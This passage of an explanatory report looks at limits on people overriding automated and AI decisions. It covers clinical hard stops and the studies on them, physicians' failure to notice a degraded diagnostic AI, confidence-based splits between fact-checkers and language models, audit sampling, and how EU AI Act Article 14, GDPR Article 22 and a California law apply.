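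But four patients went without a drug they needed, which was the antibiotic for two of them and warfarin for the other two. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm".

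The same board had first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the second group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers watch for harm and end the trial if they found any. Without that condition, the hospitals might have seen only the fourfold rise in desired responses and kept the block.

The stop changed about 21 decisions for every delay. Whether it was worth the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled. At a hypothetical rate of one in 100, the stop would have prevented about one bleed while causing four delays, and at one in ten it would have prevented eight or nine. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review by Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), classes the trial as one that improved prescribing but not patients' outcomes.

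The ten-minute measure also has weaknesses. A clinician who reorders the drug may be right to do so. Strom noted that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, sometimes with good reason, as with some HIV patients. A pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes could also still have changed an order, and the measure would have missed it. The stop's advantage over the phone call may therefore be smaller than it looks. Both hospitals were using the phone call when the results appeared.

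### Evidence from other hard stops

The main review of the subject, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018), covers 32 studies. Most of those that measured an effect found an improvement. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops worked better in three, and the fourth, on renewing orders for restraints, found no difference.

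None of the studies compared how many patients came to harm under the two kinds of alert. The review therefore gives good reason to think that hard stops change what doctors do, but little evidence on whether they keep patients safer than alerts that doctors can dismiss.

Staff also found ways round the stops. After one hospital's note template began requiring the purpose of chemotherapy, staff avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a stop. In a third, many clinicians clicked through a compulsory pain assessment the fastest way, even when this left contradictions in the patient's notes. The loan officers who altered applicants' details did much the same, but a false entry in a medical record can also mislead the next doctor who reads it.

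The later, broader review by Bell and colleagues covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts but does not separate hard stops from other alerts. Of these studies, 58 reported better prescribing. The share was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13, or 62%) than among the other studies (50 of 56, or 89%). The trials are probably the better guide, because most of the other studies compared prescribing before and after the alert was introduced, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal differences. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, and one found a rise in surgical infections, though the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

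### What makes a stop safer

The delays in Philadelphia suggest that a hard stop needs a narrow rule that is almost always right, a fast route to an exception, and someone watching for harm. The trial did not vary these features, so this is an inference from what went wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each harmful order the stop prevents avoids 1 unit of harm, and each necessary order it delays causes 20 units. The stop would then reduce harm overall only if it prevented more than 20 harmful orders for every necessary order it delayed.

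| Out of 100 blocked orders | Harm prevented | Harm from delays | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 harmful, 2 necessary | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| 95 harmful, 5 necessary | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| 95 harmful, 5 necessary, 4 of them released in time | 95 | 20 | 75 |

Even a rule that is right 95% of the time does slightly more harm than good here. With a fast process for exceptions, the rule does more good than harm, provided that the process doesn't also let many of the harmful orders through.

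Real alerts can fall short of 95%. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of warnings about newer blood thinners, found that 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the patient's data were incomplete. The team also quickly found and fixed two further faults in the design or operation of the alerts. Doctors could have ignored a false warning, but a hard stop would have made them prove the computer wrong before treating the patient.

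A sound rule can also fire at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk warning that relied on the patient's long-term problem list, which might include an old diagnosis of depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. Another alert, meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital, fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

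In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians who wanted the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia could get an exception by entering that reason on the order, but those who wanted it for any other reason had to phone, which was slower. A longer list of accepted reasons would have shortened some of those delays, but it would also have made it easier to pick a false one. Making the call quicker would avoid that problem, because a pharmacist can ask questions, but it requires having a pharmacist available overnight.

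Whoever monitors the stop has to follow up the patients whose orders it blocked, because the number of dropped orders does not measure harm. A patient who wrongly goes without warfarin would be counted as a success. Hospitals also need to involve the doctors. In the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed, staff accepted hard stops more readily where the hospital had consulted them, revised the design several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

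### When the doctor cannot see the error

A doctor who meets a hard stop can usually see which rule blocked the order and judge whether that rule fits the patient. A learned model may give only an answer, so the doctor has to examine the same evidence again to judge it. If the doctor cannot tell whether the answer is right, being free to overrule the AI may be of little use.

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. According to Neely's (2026) commentary on the study, *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

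One group had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is a common proposal for making people less dependent on AI. It did not improve performance, and in the final block the physicians who judged first did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first (52% versus 65%). Some of that gap may be chance because there were so few participants, but the result does not support the idea that judging first is enough to protect people from a failing AI.

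Neely notes that the study tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may itself have made the task harder. A gradual failure might be harder to notice, though it would do less damage at any one time.

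Older studies found similar failures. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Correct advice made physicians reading heart tracings more accurate than they were unaided, but wrong advice made them far less accurate. In the heart-sound study, when the AI was wrong every time in the last block, physicians let about 42% of its errors stand.

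This weakens the case for full control as a safeguard. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it (BMJ Future Health, 2026). *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warned against relying on doctors' watchfulness. A hospital that counts on its doctors to notice a failing system may keep using it for a long time.

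The study does not support limiting the doctors, however, because the AI failed. If reliability means the share of the AI's answers that were right, physicians in the first block would have been right 90% of the time, instead of 81%, had they accepted every answer. A hospital that looked only at that block might ban overrides. In the last block, the ban would have reduced accuracy to zero, while physicians with full control got 58% right, all by overriding the AI.

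A hospital that tracked how often all its doctors overrode the AI could also have spotted the failure, even though few of the physicians realised that the system had got worse. In the first block, physicians overrode at most 29% of the AI's answers. That upper limit assumes they corrected all 10 of its errors in every 100 cases and introduced 19 of their own, which would leave them at their actual accuracy of 81%. In the last block, they overrode at least 58%, so the override rate at least doubled. As with the cap on the shop's managers, a strict limit on overrides would have hidden this increase unless the software recorded attempted overrides.

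Neely reports that the study also favours monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. He proposes planting known errors in the cases reviewers see, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the AI must defer to a person. A hospital would have to plant the errors in test cases or reveal them before treatment began.

### Doctor, AI and both together

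A failing AI is an extreme case, and doctors often do better with a working one than without it. HealthDay (2026) describes a study by Rancier and colleagues of 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. Primary-care clinicians detected 92.3% of the targeted cases of valve disease with an AI-enabled stethoscope, compared with 46.2% with an ordinary one. Knowable Magazine reports that an analysis of 43 colonoscopy trials found that doctors detected more polyps when they used AI, which can point out suspicious tissue during the examination.

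Both results measure how much doctors find, not how often they are right. A stethoscope that flagged every patient would detect 100% of valve disease, but it would be wrong about every healthy patient. Deciding whether to limit doctors' overrides also requires knowing how well the AI does alone, which a comparison of doctors with and without AI doesn't show. If the AI in the stethoscope would have detected 98% of cases by itself, with no more false alarms, then doctors were rejecting correct warnings and a limit might help. If it would have detected 85%, doctors were catching cases the AI missed, and a limit could prevent that.

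AI predictions can also make doctors' diagnoses worse, as they did for radiologists under some conditions in an experiment cited in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). The paper offers an explanation called correlation neglect, in which doctors treat the AI as an independent second opinion when it is partly based on evidence they have already used.

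Suppose 20% of patients like this one have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. A positive blood test multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 50%. The AI uses the same test result and nothing else, so it also estimates 50%. If the doctor treats that estimate as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, the result is 80%, which is much too high because the AI added no new information.

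In the model by Amin and colleagues, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps the doctor. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does more harm than good, but a stronger one makes the pair better than either alone. With high overlap, the best choice is always either the doctor alone or the AI alone. If the AI keeps improving and doctors do not learn to use its advice better, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice at every level of overlap.

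The model does not include limits on overriding, but the blood-test example can illustrate their effect. If the hospital let the doctor move the AI's estimate by at most 10 percentage points, the doctor would stop at 60%, much closer to the correct 50%. But suppose the doctor has also noticed a symptom that is not in the AI's data and that multiplies the odds by another 4. The correct probability is then 80%. Without the cap, a doctor who still counts the blood test twice would reach about 94%, 14 points too high. The cap would hold the estimate at 60%, 20 points too low.

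## Fact-checkers who decide only the cases the AI is unsure of

Capping how far a doctor may move the AI's estimate, or giving people a short list of labels to choose from, limits the person's choice in every case. An organisation can instead split the cases by the AI's confidence, automating some and leaving people free to decide the rest.

### How the split works

Suppose the AI estimates the probability that a statement is true:

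1. If the estimate is above an upper cut-off, the system marks the statement true. If it is below a lower cut-off, the system marks it false. Nobody reviews either decision.
2. If the estimate falls between the cut-offs, the statement goes to a fact-checker, who may overrule the AI freely.
3. The organisation chooses whether the fact-checker sees the estimate.

The best cut-offs depend on whether the AI or the fact-checkers are more accurate at each level of the AI's confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in three confidence bands.

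| AI's confidence | Cases | AI would get right | People would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 470 | 440 |
| Middle | 300 | 225 | 216 |
| Low | 200 | 110 | 130 |
| All | 1,000 | 805 | 786 |

If people decide only the low-confidence cases, the organisation gets 825 right, more than either the AI or people would alone. If they also decide the middle band, the total falls to 816, because the AI gets a quarter of those cases wrong and people get slightly more wrong.

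An AI's low confidence in an answer is not enough reason to hand the question to a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked at the questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model got 37.7% of them right, while people without AI help got 28.4%.

### Measuring people's accuracy at each estimate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to find the best split without testing every possible one. Their method uses a single curve, V, where V(x) is the share of cases people get right when the AI shows them the estimate x.

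To measure the curve, they asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each from a collection based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements in the collection were true. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading language model in July 2024, and could search the web, which the model could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20.

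The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80%, for example, were true. The researchers calibrated them by sorting the model's raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

The table compares people's accuracy with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which means answering "true" when the estimate is above 50% and "false" when it is below.

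| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Following the AI | People who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse otherwise. The best rule therefore lets the AI decide every case outside that range.

The curve also shows how much of the AI's estimate people should see. Suppose the estimate is 24% for half the statements and 81% for the other half. People who see these estimates are right 76% of the time. If they saw only the average estimate, about 53%, they would be right about 63% of the time. V is lowest in the middle and bends upwards towards both ends, so showing the exact estimate is best for every case that a person decides. If confident estimates had made people much lazier, the curve could have bent the other way, and hiding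 some estimates might have been better. This may have been true for Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who did worse with the better AI.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. An estimate of 70% must therefore have the same effect on their accuracy whether it comes from one clear reading or from averaging many cases at 50% and 90%.

### Accuracy under each arrangement

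Two months later, the researchers tested five arrangements with new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each arrangement, in random order. The table shows the accuracy V predicted and what the researchers measured. Times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
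| People decide everything and see no estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide unsure cases and see no estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide unsure cases and see the exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

The 73.5% comes from the original 1,501 participants, who had worked under that arrangement. The predictions were furthest off for people who saw no estimates. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o found easy were slightly easier for people too.

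GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The best split improved on that by 1.6 percentage points, so Agarwal and colleagues did find complementarity. Showing people the estimate on the cases the AI was unsure of added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A fact-checker learns little from an estimate near 50%.

The AI's estimates become much more useful when a person must decide every case. They raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and a simpler display with only three possible estimates worked just as well. But accuracy was still about a point below that of the AI alone. Compared with the best split, forbidding automation lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled the time people spent.

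### Why people did worse than the AI they could see

People could have matched the AI's accuracy on the cases it was confident about by copying its answers, but they often trusted their own research too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

The researchers estimated how much weight the fact-checkers gave to the AI and to their own evidence. Judging their own evidence correctly would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. Telling the fact-checkers how good the AI is would therefore have done little. Showing them how often they were wrong when they felt certain might have helped more.

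Professionals may need the opposite advice. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

The participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. The researchers found that this drop in effort made people's own evidence only slightly less reliable, so it explains little of the lost accuracy.

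A statistical formula that combined each person's probability with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the best split. Using separate cut-offs for people with different abilities would not have helped much either.

### What changes with a stronger AI

The August 2026 version of the study uses the original curve V and a sample of 5,000 statements to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, the model alone gets 86.4% right. The best split raises accuracy to only 86.7%, and the share of statements that go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%. People still do better than the model on those statements, but usually by very little.

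Forbidding automation lowers predicted accuracy more here than with GPT-4o. If people decided every case and saw the estimates, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.7 points below the best split. With GPT-4o, the predicted loss on the same sample is 1.6 points.

The researchers recruited no new participants, so the prediction assumes that people respond to an estimate of 60% the same way whichever model produces it. They also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

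### People and AI checking an AI's answers

AI developers use both people and other AI systems to check whether their systems' answers are accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a way to divide this work between people and an AI, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

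The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict on the 280 sentences, about one in seven, where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the replacement raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

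The researchers then tested nine kinds of help for people deciding these cases. Only showing the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved on no help, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. A relevant quotation can still be useful in cases where the AI is unsure and its verdict is a poor guide.

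The split reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority verdicts from people who saw this evidence. Practice may explain part of the gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. In that round, the evidence no longer helped individuals, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation's cut-offs may therefore stop suiting its staff if it sets them only once.

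The researchers also set the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain may be somewhat too high. The split also relied on several people per sentence, which many organisations could not afford for every doubtful case.

### When confidence does not reveal the errors

Two later studies, both co-led by Rishub Jain, who also co-led the DeepMind study, found little or no gain on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues tested splits on 1,586 questions from eight collections, including reasoning puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the questions they kept for testing, the best split was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

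In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 cases like those that people overseeing AI might face, such as judging whether an AI's plan is unsafe. People's majority answers were right 62.5% of the time and the AI's 65.3%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time. But across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of answers, the best rules for each averaged 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

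Calibration alone is not enough to decide which cases should go to the AI and which to a person. If an AI is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose the cases a person should decide. The confidence has to be lower on the cases the AI gets wrong. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers on the deception tasks.

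### Limiting what loan specialists see

If people must keep the final say in every case, an organisation can still change how much of the AI's output they see. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who decided whether to approve simplified versions of real applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's exact score for the chance of repayment, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

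Hiding the exact score can help people who misread it. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, which is enough for approval in this task. A specialist who sees 55% may refuse over a small doubt about the application. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the specialist can't tell this applicant from one at 90%, and is more likely to approve.

Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. They were 6 points more accurate than those without AI. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between people with the exact score and an ideal decision-maker. Agarwal and colleagues point out that automation would have done even better, because the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's.

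The result may not carry over to people with private information. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant has lost her job, which divides her odds of repaying by six. If her score was 95%, her chance of repaying falls to about 76%, and approval is still right. If it was 60%, her chance falls to 20%. An officer who sees only "above 50%" can't tell whether to approve the loan. The fact-checkers, who found useful evidence of their own, were no more accurate with three possible estimates than with exact ones.

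The best threshold may also differ between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that personal thresholds would add another 2.5 points on average and change the display for about 45% of specialists. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), they registered a second experiment that adapts the AI's signals to each underwriter's past decisions.

### Confident errors that nobody reviews

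A split can fail badly if the AI's confidence stops matching its error rate. In the three-band example, suppose a new kind of case cuts the AI's accuracy in the high band from 94% to 84%, but its stated confidence stays the same. The organisation then gets 775 cases right instead of 825. If people's accuracy has not changed, they would get 786 right by deciding every case themselves. The staff may not notice the problem, because they see only the low-confidence cases, where nothing has changed.

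People may never review many of the errors, even when the split is working well. In the DeepMind study, the AI decided 1,638 sentences and, by the study's own figures, got about 125 wrong. People decided 280 and got about 80 wrong. The AI's error rate on its share was much lower, but about three-fifths of the final errors were in sentences that no person would have checked under the rule. Shi and colleagues likewise warn that splitting by confidence may keep confidently wrong answers from human reviewers.

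Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can recalibrate its AI as conditions slowly change if it has cases with known answers. Such cases are harder to collect when staff check only those the AI is unsure of. The organisation then doesn't find out whether the AI's confident answers were right, just as a court doesn't find out how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

People who see only the cases the AI is unsure of may also lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Suppose 2% of insurance claims are fraudulent, but 30% of those the AI refers to staff are. If a warning sign is five times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, it raises the chance of fraud to 68% among referred claims but only to 9% among all claims. A checker who has seen only referred claims for a year might accuse many honest customers if the AI broke down and every claim came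 to staff. The experiments on splitting cases were too short to show how quickly people might lose their sense of an ordinary case. The fact-checkers who saw no estimate on the unsure cases were also shown what share of those statements were true, which staff may not know in practice.

### How many audits it takes to notice

The usual response to these problems is to audit a random sample of the automated cases. An audit won't catch most individual errors, but it can show when the error rate has risen. Small samples don't do this reliably. Suppose the normal error rate is 2% and the organisation wants to detect a rise to 4%. It sets an alarm at a number of errors that the sample would rarely reach at the normal rate.

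| Cases audited | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 450 | 15 or more | 4% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 29 or more | 3% | 97% |

An organisation therefore needs about 450 audits to have an 80% chance of noticing that its error rate has doubled. If it automates 8,600 cases a month, it could audit about 5% of them. A rise from 2% to 4% would add about 172 errors in the month before the audits could detect it. An organisation that automates only 500 cases a month would have to audit nearly all of them, which would cancel most of the saving, or take much longer to detect the rise.

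Sampling by type of case can reveal some problems sooner. Suppose the overall error rate reaches 4% because the rate in one group, which makes up 5% of all cases, has jumped from 2% to 42%. Auditing ten cases from that group would find at least two errors 96% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time before the jump. But the organisation must have identified the right group in advance.

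These calculations assume the auditors are always right. If they misjudge 5% of cases in either direction, they will report an error rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 2%, and 8.6% when it is 4%. The organisation then needs about 1,300 audits for the same 80% chance of noticing the difference. The fact-checkers who worked without the AI's estimates were wrong 31% of the time, so auditors need more time, better sources or more training than ordinary reviewers. They should also judge each case before they see the AI's answer, or they may repeat its mistakes.

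Mixing the audited cases unmarked into the normal queue would also keep reviewers familiar with ordinary cases. If staff decide 1,400 cases a month that the AI is unsure of, and the system adds 450 audits, the AI will have been confident about roughly a quarter of the cases they see.

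## The law on the power to override

Depending on the decision and the country, it may be unlawful for an organisation to let an AI settle the cases it is confident about without a person deciding them, or to have a person handle every case but cap how many of the AI's results they can override. The main laws are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on the powers of people who oversee AI; Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on decisions made without a person; and a 2026 California law on firing and disciplining workers. None of the three mentions short lists, caps or rations, so anyone designing a limit has to work out how they apply.

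### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the courts among the areas covered, and also products such as medical devices. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably excludes most hospital hard stops.

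Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that supplies the system must make it possible for the overseer to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
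- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation using the system must give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Article 14 warns about over-reliance but not about wrongful overrides. The recruiters who made 11 more errors per 100 applications than their AI would have made needed a warning about overrides instead.

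The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five powers, and the oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The main legal question is how far these words allow limits on the power to override.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

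The two-person rule limits the human's final say, but it restricts accepting the AI's output, not overriding it. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right, and each checker confirms 95% of the right matches and 20% of the wrong ones. One checker would confirm 855 right matches and 20 wrong ones. Two checkers who err independently would both confirm about 812 right matches and 4 wrong ones. If both mistake the same resemblance for a match, the second checker adds much less protection.

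### Dates and guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Most had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 14 itself.

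The Act covers a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to The Legal 500, though a stricter rule applies to systems for public authorities. A bank that adds a cap on overrides to an older credit system in 2028 might therefore bring that system under the Act, if the cap counts as a significant design change.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Under them, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an employer can't avoid Article 14 by having a manager sign off the AI's ranking of job applicants. The Legal 500's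 *AI In HR* (2026), which still described the guidance as a draft in November, adds that what counts is the AI's actual influence on the decision.

### Two readings of a limit

On a strict reading, the overseer must be able to depart from the AI's output in any case, in either direction and by any amount. The words "in any particular situation" rule out a monthly quota of overrides, since the overseer could use it up before the month ends. A planner who may change a number by at most 10% can't reverse it, and a police officer who may only raise a risk level, as in VioGén, can't override one that is too high.

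| Limit | What the strict reading objects to | An exception that might answer the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | The person can't choose an answer the AI left out | A button that sets the list aside |
| Cap on adjustments | The person can't make a large correction | A colleague who may go beyond the cap |
| One-way override | The person can't correct errors in one direction | A supervisor who may correct them |
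| Ration | The person can't override once the ration is gone | Extra overrides on request |

A flexible reading starts from the purpose of oversight, which is to minimise risks to health, safety and rights. If trials show that a limit on human control reduces those risks, full control would be neither appropriate nor proportionate. The article also gives its powers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", who need not be the people who handle each case. A bank could cap its loan officers' adjustments and assign oversight to a senior colleague who has no cap.

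When an AI gives a person a short list of labels, whether the person can override its output depends on what counts as the output. The person can override the classifier's top label by choosing another label from the list, but can override the list itself only by choosing a label outside it.

The strict reading seems stronger when a limit allows no exceptions, because "as appropriate and proportionate" more naturally describes how a supplier provides a power than whether the power exists. The flexible reading becomes much more plausible when there is a workable exception, provided that the senior colleague has the time and information to use it. No court has yet had to choose between the two readings, because the duties haven't started.

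An organisation relying on the flexible reading would need evidence about harm as well as a gain in average accuracy, because a cap can prevent many small errors and still increase the risk to health. Most studies of hard stops did not collect this evidence.

### Stopping the system is a different power

Article 14 lists the power to override and the power to halt separately, and they deal with different failures. An override corrects a single case, such as that of the loan applicant whose file the credit agency has mixed up with a stranger's. It would help her more than halting the system, which would also disrupt everyone else's application. A halt suits a fault that affects many cases at once, such as the database queries that returned zeros at the child-welfare hotline.

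A design can therefore restrict overrides and still let people stop the system. This partly addresses the danger that the restriction will keep a failing AI in use. But someone has to decide when to stop it, usually before they are sure that anything is wrong.

Suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications a day. With the AI and a strict limit on overrides, it normally gets 50 wrong. A fault would raise that to 250, while staff working without the AI get 100 wrong. Halting the AI for a day costs 50 extra errors if there is no fault and saves 150 if there is one. With a probability p of a fault, halting is worthwhile when

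150p > 50(1 − p)

or when p is above 25%. The person with the stop button should use it well before a fault seems likelier than not. They may be reluctant to, since colleagues will notice every false alarm. The lender could make this easier by agreeing in advance that a certain number of attempted overrides triggers a halt.

A stop button alone probably doesn't satisfy Article 14. If it did, the separate power to override in a particular situation would add nothing. That power also includes choosing not to use the system in a particular case. Someone who may set the AI aside for one applicant and decide from scratch has full control over that application, even if adjustments to the score are capped.

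### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a person must contribute for a decision to fall outside that description.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

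The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumers whose score was too low. If only the lender's later step counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

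Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to object before it applies. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, but its reasoning may matter for limits inside a single organisation. In the bank example, officers may move a credit score by up to 20 points around a cutoff of 600, so they cannot approve any of the 400 applicants, out of 1,000, who score below 580. Even if an officer reads all 400 files, the score determines every refusal, and it would be hard to argue that those refusals involve a human decision.

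If so, the bank would have to meet one of the three exceptions and give refused applicants a way to reach someone who can change the outcome. A reviewer bound by the same cap could not do that for an applicant with a score of 540. The bank could keep the cap for ordinary processing and exempt its reviewers.

Under that arrangement, a person has the final say only when someone complains. This avoids many wrongful overrides but leaves some errors uncorrected. If 40 of the 400 refusals are wrong and 10 of those 40 applicants ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer will miss the other 30. Those 30 applicants will probably include people who don't know their rights or can't wait for the loan.

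The two European laws therefore create the most difficulty for different designs. Article 14 poses a problem for caps and short lists, because they restrict the person overseeing a case. It doesn't clearly require a person to decide each case, so it may allow a split by confidence if an overseer can step in. Article 22 poses a problem for the split, because the system acts on the automated cases without a person deciding them.

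The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that the existing rules remain in force until the EU agrees a final text.

### California's rule on firing

Governor Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, according to the California Employment Law Report (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, had said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the United States.

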